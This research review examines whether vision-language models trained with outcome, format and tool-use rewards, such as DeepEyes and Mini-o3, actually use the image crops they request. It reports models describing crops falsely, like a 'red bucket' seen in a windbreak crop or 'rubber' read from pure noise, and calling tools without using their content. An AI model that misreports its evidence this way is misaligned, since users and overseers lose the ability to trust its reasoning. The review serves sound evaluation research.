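# Faithfulness of Multimodal Reasoning Trained with Outcome and Format Rewards

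## How models reason with images and what their training rewards

Vision-language models take images and text as input and produce text. Some recent ones produce interleaved reasoning, in which text steps alternate with images that the model requests or generates before it answers, usually enlarged pieces of the original picture. OpenAI's o3 model made the practice well known in 2025 under the name "thinking with images", and several research groups have since trained their own models to do it. They mostly use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a question, each attempt is scored, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The score usually depends on the final answer and the form of the output, and sometimes includes points simply for using an image tool. Researchers disagree about whether such training produces reasoning that depends on the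 images and describes them truthfully.

In a hypothetical example, a user asks a model for the colour of a child's bucket in a photograph of a crowded beach. The bucket is near the left edge and only a few pixels wide. The model requests an enlarged view, but its coordinates are wrong, and the crop shows a striped windbreak and no bucket. The model then generates "The enlarged view shows a red bucket" and answers "red", which is the correct colour.

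This counts as a success in accuracy statistics, but it is a fairly serious failure for anyone who treats the crop as evidence, because the crop doesn't support the answer and the sentence about it is false. The right answer must have come from somewhere else, perhaps a blurry impression of the bucket in the full photograph or the fact that toy buckets are often red, and the user cannot tell which. If the guess had been wrong, the user would have seen the same windbreak and the same confident sentence. People like crops because they can check an answer by looking at the place it came from. A user who opens every crop would catch this error, but someone with time to do that would have little need for the model.

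Documented cases are similar to the invented one. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, give an example in which the correct answer is Mickey Mouse. When they replaced the crop that the tool returned with a random one or a plain black image, DeepEyes and Pixel Reasoner, two models from 2025, still claimed to see the target and answered correctly. CodeV, a later model, made the opposite error. It cropped the correct area but denied that the target was there, then reached the right answer after further zooms.

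### A rollout from question to answer

A rollout is one complete response sampled from the model, given instructions that list the available tools, followed by an image $I$ and a question $q$. *DeepEyes* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives its model a single tool, crop-and-zoom, and prompts it to think first, call the tool if needed, and then answer.

The model generates a first stretch of text, $z_1$. If that text ends in a tool call, generation pauses. The call is a short structured string with four numbers, the coordinates of the top-left and bottom-right corners of a rectangle, and an optional label for the object inside it. The model supplies the label before it has received the crop, so the label can only record what the model expects to find. Ordinary software outside the model then cuts the rectangle out of $I$, enlarges it and appends the result, the crop $v_1$, to the model's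 context. The model generates more text, $z_2$, now with the original image, the question, its own earlier text and the crop all available. It may call the tool again; DeepEyes could do so up to six times per rollout in training. The last stretch of text contains no call and leads to the answer $\hat{y}$. Zhao and colleagues write the whole sequence as

$$\tau = (z_1, v_1, \dots, z_K, v_K, z_{K+1}, \hat{y}),$$

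where $K$ is the number of tool calls. A direct answer without any tool is the case $K = 0$. The model generates every $z$ and the answer. It does not generate any $v$: it picks the coordinates, and the picture does the rest.

A requested crop copies pixels directly from the input image, so it cannot misrepresent that image, and its most likely error is showing the wrong region. Other systems have the model generate intermediate images, such as sketches or imagined views, which can contain objects that were not in the input. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) draws the same distinction, between "extrinsic" operations such as tools and code and "intrinsic" generation or imagination. When a model generates an image, researchers must check whether the image is true to the input before they can check whether the text is true to the image. Faithfulness is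 easier to study with crops because they mostly remove the need for the first check.

A crop contains nothing that $I$ lacked, but it can help because it represents a small region with more visual tokens, the units that the network processes. The model converts each image into a limited number of these tokens, and a tiny object gets few of them. In the reinforcement learning runs of Zhao and colleagues, the whole image received up to 10,240 visual tokens and each crop between 256 and 1,280. A region that covers one per cent of the picture therefore gets about 100 tokens in the full view and between 2.5 and 12 times as many when cropped. The extra tokens can determine whether the model reads a distant licence plate correctly, but they make no difference when it has to name the colour of a large red bus, which is clear in the original image. Researchers use tool-free accuracy to measure how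 often the same model answers correctly from the original image without tools.

### How a score becomes training

Most of these models learn through Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For each question the training program samples a group of $G$ rollouts from the current model and gives each one a reward $R_i$. It then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G) + \epsilon}.$$

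$A_i$ is the advantage of rollout $i$, std is the standard deviation, and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number that prevents division by zero. A positive advantage makes the text of that rollout more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. A clipping rule limits how far one update can move the model. Suppose that the group has 16 rollouts, as in DeepEyes, and that 4 earn a reward of 1 and 12 earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Because the model usually fails this question, each correct rollout gets a large advantage, about +1.73, while each wrong one gets about −0.58.

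The advantage is a single number for the whole rollout. It applies to every token the model generated, including the answer, the crop's coordinates and the sentence describing the crop, but not to the returned images, which the model did not produce. In the beach example, each token in the false sentence about the red bucket therefore receives the same advantage as the correct word "red". Nobody disputes this arithmetic, but there is disagreement about whether it explains the unfaithful behaviour of trained models, or whether the training questions, the starting model or a growing ability to answer without the crops are better explanations.

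When every rollout in a group earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. This happens often. In *Pixel Reasoner*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that the share of questions with uniform rewards climbed steadily to 90 per cent in one run, and they had to add a replay buffer of selected earlier rollouts to sustain training. Uniform groups also explain why small extra rewards can matter more than their size suggests. When all the answers in a group are right, or all are wrong, any extra term is the only thing that separates the rollouts, and dividing by the standard deviation scales it up.

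Researchers build $R_i$ from a few kinds of reward. An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct. A format reward depends only on whether the output has the required structure, such as correct tags or a valid tool call. A tool-use bonus rewards calling an image tool, whatever the returned image shows. A process reward scores the intermediate steps, and it is the only one of these that can distinguish a crop of the bucket from one of the windbreak.

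Liu and colleagues offer a worked example of a process reward. To the usual terms for accuracy and format they add a third that depends on the crops:

$$R = r_{\mathrm{acc}} + r_{\mathrm{format}} + \alpha \, r_s \, r_m, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

Here $r_s$ is 1 if a separate, larger vision-language model can answer the question correctly from the crops alone, and 0 otherwise. The factor $r_m$ is the group's average number of visual tokens in crops per rollout, divided by the number in this rollout. A rollout that uses half the average has $r_m = 2$. Without that factor, the model could earn the reward by "cropping" the entire picture, which is enough to answer from but doesn't show the user which part mattered. This reward takes more compute because a second model has to inspect each rollout's crops during training, but it doesn't need humans to annotate the right region.

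### What DeepEyes and Pixel Reasoner are paid for

Both models start from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters. In both cases, the researchers added a reward for tool use because the models otherwise stopped using the tool. Using the tool is not enough to earn the reward, and the additional conditions differ between the two models.

The reward in DeepEyes is

$$R(\tau) = R_{\mathrm{acc}}(\tau) + R_{\mathrm{format}}(\tau) + \mathbb{1}[R_{\mathrm{acc}}(\tau) > 0]\, R_{\mathrm{tool}}(\tau).$$

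The first term is an outcome reward, the second is a format reward that penalises badly structured output, and the third is the tool-use bonus. The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise, so the bonus requires both a correct answer and at least one tool call. Neither the formula nor the description by Zheng and colleagues makes the bonus grow with further calls. They give no numerical weights for the three terms alongside the formula. They also skip the cold start, the supervised fine-tuning on example rollouts that often precedes reinforcement learning, so the model has to learn useful cropping from rewards alone.

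Su and colleagues do use a cold start, on 7,500 example rollouts, and then train with a reward that they describe as curiosity-driven. In the notation above it reads

$$R(\tau) = r(\tau) + \alpha \cdot \max(H - \mathrm{RaPR}(q),\, 0) \cdot \mathbb{1}[K > 0] + \beta \cdot \min(N - K,\, 0).$$

The outcome reward $r$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and there is no separate format term. RaPR, the "rate of pixel-space reasoning", is the share of rollouts for question $q$ that use a visual operation (cropping an image or selecting frames from a video). The second term gives a bonus to any rollout that uses a visual operation, whether or not its answer is correct, but only while RaPR is below the threshold $H$. The last term penalizes every visual operation beyond the first $N$.

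Su and colleagues set $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 0.05$, $H = 0.3$ and $N = 1$, with eight rollouts per question. If one of the eight rollouts uses the tool, it receives a bonus of $0.5 \times (0.3 - 0.125) = 0.0875$. If two do, each receives 0.025. If three do, the share is 37.5 per cent, which is above $H$, so there is no bonus. Each call after the first lowers the reward by 0.05, whatever the answer. The table shows the results for different rollouts. Its Pixel Reasoner figures are for a question on which at most one of the eight rollouts uses the tool.

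| Rollout | DeepEyes | Pixel Reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, no tool call | $R_{\mathrm{acc}} + R_{\mathrm{format}}$ | 1 |
| Correct, one call | $R_{\mathrm{acc}} + R_{\mathrm{format}} + R_{\mathrm{tool}}$ | 1.0875 |
| Correct, three calls | $R_{\mathrm{acc}} + R_{\mathrm{format}} + R_{\mathrm{tool}}$ | 0.9875 |
| Wrong, one call | $R_{\mathrm{format}}$ | 0.0875 |
| Wrong, no tool call | $R_{\mathrm{format}}$ | 0 |

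These amounts matter little next to a reward of 1 for a correct answer when a group is mixed, but they determine the advantages when it is uniform. If all 16 DeepEyes rollouts for a question are correct and well formed, and 12 of them called the tool, each of the 12 gets an advantage of about +0.58 and each of the other 4 gets about −1.73. The size of $R_{\mathrm{tool}}$ cancels out, so a bonus of 0.1 has practically the same effect as a bonus of 1. In Pixel Reasoner, the bonus can lead training to reinforce an attempt that ended in a wrong answer. If all eight answers are wrong and only one rollout used a tool, and called it once, its bonus of 0.0875 becomes an advantage of about +2.65.

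That second effect is deliberate, and is meant to prevent what Su and colleagues call a "learning trap", in which a model that is still bad at using the tool fails more often with it and so learns to avoid it before it can improve. In their run without the bonus, the share of rollouts with a visual operation fell from about 55 per cent to zero within 240 training steps. With the bonus, the share dipped, stayed flat for some 150 steps and then climbed to around 80 per cent. At that level most questions are well above the 30 per cent threshold and earn no bonus, so the bonus mainly matters earlier in training.

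Zheng and colleagues saw the same collapse in a version of DeepEyes trained without the bonus. They also trained a version whose bonus did not require a correct answer. Their tests include two widely used benchmarks of high-resolution visual search. V\*, which Wu and Xie introduced in 2024, consists of questions about the attributes and spatial relations of small objects in large photographs, with annotations of the objects' locations. HR-Bench, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, has similar questions about fine details in even larger images, in 4K and 8K versions. On V\*, the versions with no bonus and with an unconditional bonus both scored 87.4 per cent, while the version that tied the bonus to correctness scored 90.1 per cent. Zheng and colleagues conclude that rewarding the action is not enough unless the reward is tied to correct outcomes.

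A correct answer does not guarantee a relevant crop, because neither formula has a term that depends on what any $v_i$ shows. A rollout with a crop of the windbreak and a rollout with a crop of the bucket receive the same reward if they make the same number of calls and give the same answer. The outcome reward does favour useful crops indirectly when the model cannot answer a question from the full image, since rollouts with useful crops will then be right more often. Zheng and colleagues have some evidence that this happens, as the overlap between DeepEyes's crops and the annotated target regions improved during training. The strength of this effect depends on how many training questions need a crop.

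Zhao and colleagues compare several other systems that also start from Qwen2.5-VL-7B but are trained differently. Mini-o3 learned to crop and zoom through reinforcement learning aimed at longer sequences of tool calls. Thyme was also trained with reinforcement learning, but it runs code instead of calling a fixed crop function. CodeV was trained with supervised fine-tuning on 333,000 examples and a process reward for zooming into the region that contains the target.

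### Three things that "faithful" can mean

The word "faithful" came to this field from research on explanations of language models. Liu and colleagues adopt the definition from Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), which calls an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction, whether or not it is persuasive. The definition is hard to apply directly because nobody can easily observe that process in a network with billions of parameters. Interleaved reasoning adds to the difficulty because the explanation consists partly of images. Researchers instead test narrower properties, and they do not all test the same one.

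Causal use means that the content of an intermediate image affects the answer. The natural test is to replace the crop with something else and see whether $\hat{y}$ changes. Liu and colleagues replace it with random noise, and in such experiments the answers of current models often stay the same. Truthful description means that the text says what the intermediate image shows. Zhao and colleagues mainly use "faithful" in this sense, and they state explicitly that a model that zooms into the wrong region can still be faithful if its text says that the region is wrong. Sufficiency means that the intermediate images alone contain enough information to answer the question. Liu and colleagues check this by giving a second model only the crops and comparing its answer with the correct one. For example, a perfect close-up of a dog is insufficient if the question is whether the dog is left or right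 of a bicycle.

The beach rollout fails on truthful description and on sufficiency, and probably on causal use as well. Often, though, the three come apart.

Su and colleagues show a rollout in which Pixel Reasoner is given a long infographic about the Marvel films and asked in which film Tony Stark builds armour to save his life. The model first crops the title at the top. It then states that the relevant section is not visible in the crop and that it needs to zoom again. Its second crop shows the right panel, and it answers "Iron Man". The first crop gave no evidence for the answer, but the model described it truthfully, so a user following the rollout would not have been misled. The cold start may explain this truthfulness. In 70 per cent of the image examples that taught the model to crop, Su and colleagues had inserted one or two bad crops before the right one, so the model had seen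 many demonstrations of how to recover from one before it received any reward.

Conversely, a good crop can make no difference to the answer. Zhao and colleagues quote a DeepEyes rollout in which the model is asked the colour of a cart. The model states that the cart is green and that the correct option is therefore D, and only then calls the tool. Suppose the crop shows a green cart and the text that follows describes it accurately. The crop is then sufficient and the description truthful, but the model had already given its answer before the crop existed. This order does not fully settle the question of causal use, because a crop that showed a blue cart might have changed the answer. Testing that requires an intervention.

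Crops do sometimes change a model's answer, and the change can be for the worse. Zheng and colleagues report one such failure on a question about the colour of an awning. DeepEyes first hypothesised that the awning was green and zoomed in to confirm it. Its second crop showed something blue instead of the awning, which caused the model to switch to a wrong answer.

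## Whether the intermediate images change the answer

In October 2025, Liu and colleagues replaced the image crops in rollouts from DeepEyes and Pixel Reasoner to test whether the crops affected the models' answers. They also altered the text of the same rollouts to compare the effects of the two changes.

### Noise in the crops, mistakes in the text

The experiment used only rollouts in which the model had called the tool, and set the sampling temperature to 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output. The visual edit replaced the crops with random noise and left the rollout's text unchanged. The text edit kept the crops and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to insert a mistake into the text. The model under test then generated a final answer from the edited rollout. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on V\*.

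| Model | Unedited | Noise crops | Altered text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 89.00 | 88.48 | 75.92 |
| Pixel Reasoner | 87.43 | 87.98 | 79.23 |

Of the 191 questions in V\*, DeepEyes answered one fewer correctly with noise and 25 fewer with the altered text. Pixel Reasoner did very slightly better with noise than with its real crops. Liu and colleagues concluded that the visual evidence has little effect on these models' answers, which depend on their text.

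They checked the differences with McNemar's test, which is designed for cases where a model answers the same questions twice. It counts only the questions whose result changed between right and wrong. If an edit makes no systematic difference, changes from right to wrong should be about as common as changes from wrong to right. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as lopsided as the one observed. For the altered text it was 0.0001 for both models. A net change of one question, as with the noise crops, can never be significant in this test.

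In a later version of the paper, Liu and colleagues replaced the noise with crops from the same picture that barely overlapped the region the model had requested. DeepEyes lost 1.05 points on V\* (p = 0.69) and Pixel Reasoner lost 1.64 (p = 0.38). Neither model lost more than 0.75 points on HR-Bench.

### Problems with the comparison

These results are weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than they appear, because the visual edit leaves the text unchanged, and the text may already contain what the crop showed. Suppose the model in the beach example had cropped the right spot and then generated "The enlarged view shows a red bucket". The edit would remove the picture but keep the sentence. A model that had read the colour from the crop, written it down and answered from that sentence would give the same answer after the edit, and so would a model that had never used the crop. The experiment can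 therefore detect only influence that doesn't pass through the text.

The two edits are also unequal, because the altered text supports a particular wrong answer and the noise image doesn't. GPT-4o's instructions were to pick a wrong value from the question's answer options and change every mention to match, so "the cart is green" might become "the cart is black" throughout. It is not very surprising that a false statement like this does more harm than a missing picture. A fairer test would compare the altered text with a doctored crop showing a black cart, or the noise image with deleted or garbled text.

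DeepEyes still answered about three quarters of the questions correctly when its text was rewritten to support a wrong option. A model that relied only on its text would have done much worse, so the right answers must have come from the original photograph or the real crops, which the text edit left in place.

A non-significant result is also weak evidence that an effect is absent. The V\* figures for DeepEyes with misplaced crops are consistent with four answers changing from right to wrong and two from wrong to right, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from a loss of about 3.6 points to a gain of 1.5. On the 800 questions of the 4K version of HR-Bench, the interval is narrower, from a loss of about 1.8 points to a gain of 0.3. It is somewhat too narrow, because HR-Bench repeats its questions with the answer options in a different order, so the results are not independent. A large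 effect on accuracy seems unlikely on these benchmarks, but a small one is quite possible.

The hardest objection to answer is that the original photograph stays in the model's context throughout. If the model can read the answer there, removing a crop doesn't lower accuracy, even if the model uses crops well when it needs them. Accuracy can fall substantially only if the crops were helping or if their replacements mislead the model.

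### Corrupting the crops while the rollout is running

A larger audit by Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, avoids some of these problems. They tested DeepEyes, Pixel Reasoner, Mini-o3, Thyme and two sizes of Qwen3-VL, a newer family of open vision-language models. Their five benchmarks were V\*, the two versions of HR-Bench, VisualProbe (open-ended visual search) and MME-RealWorld-Lite (high-resolution photographs of real scenes).

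They start from a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. With $T$ for a tool call and the earlier symbols for the image, question, crop and answer, it contains three routes to the answer:

$$(I, q) \to \hat{y}, \qquad (I, q) \to T \to v \to \hat{y}, \qquad (I, q) \to T \to \hat{y}.$$

On the direct route, the model answers from the original image. On the route through $v$, the call selects a region and the content of the crop informs the answer. Only this route involves causal use of the crop. On the remaining route, a shortcut, making the call shifts the answer regardless of what it returns. For example, a model that has just requested a closer look at "the red bucket" may become more likely to answer "red", even if the crop shows a windbreak.

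Wang and colleagues intervene at three levels. At the policy level, meaning the model's whole way of responding, they compare normal tool use with the same model without the tool and with a prompt that doesn't mention it. At the rollout level, they corrupt every crop. At the step level, they change one crop and keep everything before it the same.

Wang and colleagues' rollout-level method addresses the objection about fixed text. When the model requests a crop, the software returns one of the same shape from a random place in the picture, and the model generates its next text in response to that wrong crop. No genuine crop ever enters the context, so the text cannot contain information from one. They considered replaying old rollouts with new images, as in the earlier experiment, but rejected this because the old text would leak what the clean crops had shown. Replaying only the old coordinates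 would prevent the leak, but the model could no longer respond to a wrong crop by looking somewhere else.

The next table shows their results on V\* as percentages. The forced-answer column comes from a control experiment on the three models that often ran out of calls.

| Model | No tool | Real crops | Random crops | Random crops, forced answer | Random-crop rollouts that hit the call limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
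| DeepEyes | 83.3 | 83.3 | 83.8 | – | 0 |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2 | 84.8 | 82.7 | – | 0 |
| Thyme | 80.2 | 83.2 | 82.2 | – | 0 |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3 | 87.8 | 23.6 | 36.6 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2 | 91.1 | 30.4 | 73.0 | 59.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0 | 86.4 | 38.2 | 69.6 | 50.3 |

Random crops changed accuracy by +0.5 points for DeepEyes, −2.1 for Pixel Reasoner, −64.2 for Mini-o3 and −60.7 for Qwen3-VL-8B. (DeepEyes scores several points lower here than in the experiment of Liu and colleagues, so comparisons are safer within a study than between studies.)

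The earlier conclusion still holds for DeepEyes. It called the tool on about four fifths of the V\* questions, and its accuracy held up even though none of its text could have come from a genuine crop. One rollout shows how this might happen. Asked what a glove was made of, the model suggested rubber before calling the tool and proposed zooming in "to confirm". The tool returned pure noise, and the model then stated that the glove was indeed made of a flexible material resembling rubber, without mentioning the noise.

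The small effect for Thyme is much weaker evidence because Thyme made only about 0.1 tool calls per question on V\*, so there were hardly any intermediate images to corrupt.

On V\*, Pixel Reasoner seems not to depend on its crops, but on MME-RealWorld-Lite it does. Its accuracy there fell from 64.4 to 49.3 per cent with random crops, and was 54.4 per cent with no tool. The V\* result alone is therefore not enough to call the model unfaithful.

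DeepEyes shows no such contrast. Depending on the benchmark, its accuracy with the tool was the same as without it or up to 1.4 points lower, and random crops changed it by at most 1.6 points in either direction. Removing crops that don't improve accuracy can't lower it, so the rollout-level test alone can't show whether DeepEyes fails to use its crops or doesn't need them.

### How much of the collapse comes from the call limit

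Some of the collapse of Mini-o3 and the Qwen3-VL models comes from the rules of the test, so not all of it is evidence that they depend on their crops. Each model could make up to 12 calls, and a rollout that reached the limit without an answer counted as wrong. When these models received a crop that didn't match their request, they often wrote that it didn't match and tried again. Mini-o3's average rose from 2.1 calls per question to 9.1, and Qwen3-VL-8B's rose from 1.1 to 6.5. On many of the lost questions, the model never gave an answer.

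Wang and colleagues therefore added the forced-answer control, in which they told the model at the limit that it could use no more tools and had to answer at once. This recovered about 70 per cent of the loss for Qwen3-VL-8B but only about 20 per cent for Mini-o3. The remaining losses compared with real crops were 18.1 points for Qwen3-VL-8B, 16.8 for Qwen3-VL-4B and 51.2 for Mini-o3. They infer that corruption destroys useful visual evidence, but accept that other reactions may contribute.

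Much of the drop in accuracy with random crops must come from something other than the loss of useful evidence. If that loss were the only effect, a model's accuracy should fall to about the level it reaches without a tool. Mini-o3 answers 82.3 per cent of the questions correctly from the original image alone, but only 36.6 per cent with random crops and a forced answer. It still had the original image, so the long run of irrelevant crops must have made its answers worse. Both Qwen3-VL models also ended up more than 10 points below their tool-free accuracy. The models' answers clearly depend on the content of the crops, but the size of the drop is a poor measure of how much information they normally get from them.

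Results with different kinds of corruption support this reading. Qwen3-VL-8B's score fell to 61.8 per cent with plain black images, a much smaller drop than with random crops. In one rollout with a black image, the model treated the image as a technical fault and answered from the original photograph. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Qwen3-VL models detect corruption but are misled by wrong images that look plausible. That would explain why Qwen3-VL-4B did better with noise than with random crops. But noise doesn't look plausible, and Qwen3-VL-8B scored 28.8 per cent with it, slightly worse than with random crops. DeepEyes stayed between 82.9 and 83.8 per cent with all three corruptions.

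Chance doesn't explain the collapse either. Across three runs with different random seeds, Mini-o3 ranged from 22.5 to 24.6 per cent, Qwen3-VL-8B from 28.8 to 36.1, and Qwen3-VL-4B from 38.2 to 46.1.

### Visual Evidence Gain

The step-level test separates the content of a crop from the effect of having made a call. Wang and colleagues stop the rollout at a given point, append the marker that opens the model's answer, and read off the probability of each answer option as the next token. They rescale these so that the options add up to 1. The probability gap is

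$$g = P(\text{correct option}) - P(\text{strongest wrong option}),$$

which runs from −1, for complete confidence in a wrong option, to 1, for complete confidence in the right one.

They take this reading three times for call $i$. The reading before the call is $g_{i-1}$. The reading after the call and its real crop is $g_i^{\mathrm{real}}$. The reading after the identical call followed by a random crop of the same shape is $g_i^{\mathrm{cf}}$, where "cf" stands for counterfactual. Each version of the call produces a marginal gain:

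$$\Delta M_i^{\mathrm{real}} = g_i^{\mathrm{real}} - g_{i-1}, \qquad \Delta M_i^{\mathrm{cf}} = g_i^{\mathrm{cf}} - g_{i-1}.$$

Visual Evidence Gain, or VEG, is the difference between them:

$$\mathrm{VEG}_i = \Delta M_i^{\mathrm{real}} - \Delta M_i^{\mathrm{cf}} = g_i^{\mathrm{real}} - g_i^{\mathrm{cf}}.$$

The two versions have the same text and call and differ only in the picture, so a difference in their answers cannot come from the starting point or from the call's direct effect on the answer.

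Suppose the bucket question offers red, blue, green and yellow. Before the call, the model gives red a probability of 0.40 and blue 0.30, a gap of 0.10. After the call and a genuine crop of the bucket, it gives red 0.85 and blue 0.10, a gap of 0.75. After the same call and a random patch of sand, it gives red 0.60 and blue 0.25, a gap of 0.35. The gap therefore grows by 0.65 with the real crop and by 0.25 with the sand, and the VEG is the difference, 0.40. Wang and colleagues average over three random crops for each call.

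These are their averages per call on V\*. "Already confident" means that the gap exceeded 0.95 before the call.

| | DeepEyes | Mini-o3 | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain with the real crop | 0.412 | 0.113 | 0.200 |
| Gain with a random crop | 0.359 | 0.051 | 0.001 |
| VEG | 0.053 | 0.063 | 0.198 |
| Calls made when already confident | 37% | 21% | 64% |
| VEG of the other calls | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.55 |

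DeepEyes's gap grows by 0.412 after a call, far more than for the other two models, but nearly nine tenths of that growth also occurs with random, irrelevant crops. Without that comparison, the growth would look like excellent use of the tool. Wang and colleagues attribute it to the shortcut. Another possibility is that DeepEyes has learned to answer only after a call, so interrupting it earlier gives an artificially poor reading. Under either explanation, the content of the crop isn't responsible for most of the growth.

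They call DeepEyes "structurally inactive", which is a little too strong. When it wasn't already confident, its average VEG was 0.10, slightly above Mini-o3's. But that average comes from a minority of calls. In most first calls made without prior confidence, the zoomed-in image hardly affected DeepEyes's preference. VEG was below 0.01 in absolute value for 73.5 per cent of these calls, compared with 16.7 per cent for Mini-o3 and 10.7 per cent for Qwen3-VL-8B. This is better evidence against DeepEyes than any of the accuracy figures, because it largely rules out the explanation that the model already knew the answer.

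A negative VEG means the real crop moved the model away from the right answer compared with a random crop. For Qwen3-VL-8B, VEG averaged +0.28 in correct rollouts and −0.20 in incorrect ones. So its crops affect its answers, and some of its errors seem to come from them. DeepEyes's switch to a wrong answer after it saw something blue instead of an awning would be a similar case.

VEG records the model's preference immediately after the crop arrives, before the model has generated any text about it, so it will understate the crop's benefit if the model needs to describe the crop first. Live corruption avoids this problem because the model can generate any amount of text before answering, but it mixes the effect of losing evidence with the effect of confusing the model. DeepEyes shows little sign of using its crops on either test, and the two tests have different faults, so the finding is fairly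 secure for that model on V\*.

### Sorting the rollouts

Wang and colleagues then use these measurements to sort whole rollouts into four groups. Rollouts without a tool call are "no-call". A rollout is "calling without looking" if the gap was above 0.95 before the first call, or if no call had a VEG of at least 0.01. It is "looking without planning" if the model benefited from a crop but then kept calling after it had become confident, or used up all its calls. The rest are "calibrated". The shares on V\* are percentages of all rollouts.

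| Model | No call | Calling without looking | Looking without planning | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 19.4 | 72.8 | 0.0 | 7.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.2 | 70.7 | 3.1 | 20.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 13.1 | 58.6 | 4.2 | 24.1 |
| Mini-o3 | 10.5 | 34.6 | 9.9 | 45.0 |

A call made when the model is already confident counts as unused because it can add very little. If the gap is 0.96, even a perfect crop can raise it by only 0.04. Wang and colleagues set the confidence threshold at 0.95 for this reason, and chose 0.01 because they regard anything less than one percentage point as practically zero. Mini-o3's result depends somewhat on the confidence threshold, with its calibrated share ranging from 33.0 to 52.4 per cent as the threshold moves from 0.80 to 0.99. The order of the models stays the same, with DeepEyes lowest and Mini-o3 highest, and the 4K version of HR-Bench gives the same order.

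The text of the rollouts is a partial check on the labels. The final answer appeared before the first call in about 58 per cent of rollouts in the "calling without looking" group, as in the green cart example, compared with about 28 per cent in the calibrated group.

However, the label "calling without looking" covers two different situations. DeepEyes and Qwen3-VL-8B have almost the same share of such rollouts, but Qwen3-VL-8B's come mostly from zooming in when its confidence is already high. When its confidence is low, its crops have a large effect. DeepEyes often makes calls that have no effect even though its confidence is low. The fix for Qwen3-VL-8B would be to train it to call the tool less often, which would do little for DeepEyes.

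"Unused" is also a misleading word for a crop that merely confirmed what the model already had right. Qwen3-VL-8B lost 60.7 points when it received random crops, but its calibrated and badly planned rollouts together make up only 24 per cent of the total. More than half of the loss must therefore involve questions where the model was classified as not using the crops. It evidently did process them, since random ones led to long searches. The real crops added no new information, but many of these rollouts would still pass a test of causal use.

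The rule also groups harmful crops with those that had no effect. It requires a VEG of at least 0.01, so if a rollout's only crop pushed an unsure model strongly towards a wrong answer, its VEG is negative and the rollout counts as "calling without looking", even though the crop had a large effect on the answer. There can't be very many such rollouts, but they are the ones in which a user would want to know what the crop did.

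Wang and colleagues also use the groups to show where the accuracy gain from having a tool comes from. They multiply each group's share of the rollouts by the average difference between tool and tool-free accuracy within it. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the calibrated group made up 20.9 per cent of rollouts and gained 36.2 points on average, so it contributed 7.6 points, more than the model's total gain of 6.9. They call the contrast between the overall gain and this small group of useful rollouts "the illusion of visual tool-use".

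The illusion is much weaker for Mini-o3. Its calibrated group gained 7.3 points and its "calling without looking" group gained 5.5, so the improvement is spread quite widely. The method itself also concentrates some of the gains in the calibrated group. VEG measures movement towards the correct answer, and a rollout counts as calibrated only if at least one of its crops produced such movement, so accuracy is likely to improve more in that group.

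### When the original image is not enough

*VisualNeedle* (2026), a benchmark of visual search in crowded scenes, tests whether crops are redundant for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro by using pictures in which the full view is rarely enough. Accuracy fell when the tool returned black images, and it also fell substantially with blurred or pixelated crops that kept the coarse content of the scene. When the tool returned randomly chosen regions, GPT-5.4 scored 23.67 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 25.67 per cent, which was higher than without tools but lower than with the crops the models had requested.

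These models depended on the fine detail in their crops, at least on questions they mostly couldn't answer otherwise. This is a counterexample to the idea that vision-language models generally ignore intermediate images. It is weaker evidence about DeepEyes, because the models differ in size and training and were tested on different questions, and little is public about the rewards used to train GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

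Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, tests redundancy by altering the original image instead of crops. Zhang blurs the region that the question is about and measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they separate. Across six models and three benchmarks of visual perception, the divergence was below 0.05 for between 40 and 97 per cent of the questions. Blurring the whole image almost always had an effect, so the models were using the image, but often not the part that the question was about.

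One of the six models Zhang tested was Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the starting model for DeepEyes and Pixel Reasoner, so a weak response to the relevant part of a picture exists before any training with a crop tool. Zhang also found that the models tended to be insensitive to the relevant part on the same questions. The average rank correlation between pairs of models was 0.40, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means a perfect match. Some questions seem to produce answers that don't depend on the relevant region, whichever model is answering.

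Zhang argues that the visual information reaches the model and then goes unused. On a set of 83 insensitive questions, a simple classifier could tell from the output of each model's image encoder whether the picture had been blurred, with 72 to 79 per cent accuracy, but the model's top answer changed on only 2 to 11 per cent of the questions. However, a blur can be detectable without removing the information needed to answer. A blurred red bucket is still red, so a model that still answers "red" is correct. The results are good evidence that many benchmark questions don't require fine detail, but weaker evidence that models ignore detail when they need it.

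### What the differences between models imply

DeepEyes, Pixel Reasoner, Thyme and Mini-o3 all started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. With random crops on V\*, Mini-o3 lost 64.2 points and the other three each lost about two or less. Their shared starting model can't explain that difference on its own.

The ability to answer without crops also cannot explain why Mini-o3 gained 5.5 points on V\* from its tool while DeepEyes gained nothing. Without a tool, DeepEyes answers 83.3 per cent of the questions correctly and Mini-o3 answers 82.3 per cent of the same questions correctly. If crops were redundant for DeepEyes merely because it could already answer from the full image, they should have been nearly as redundant for Mini-o3.

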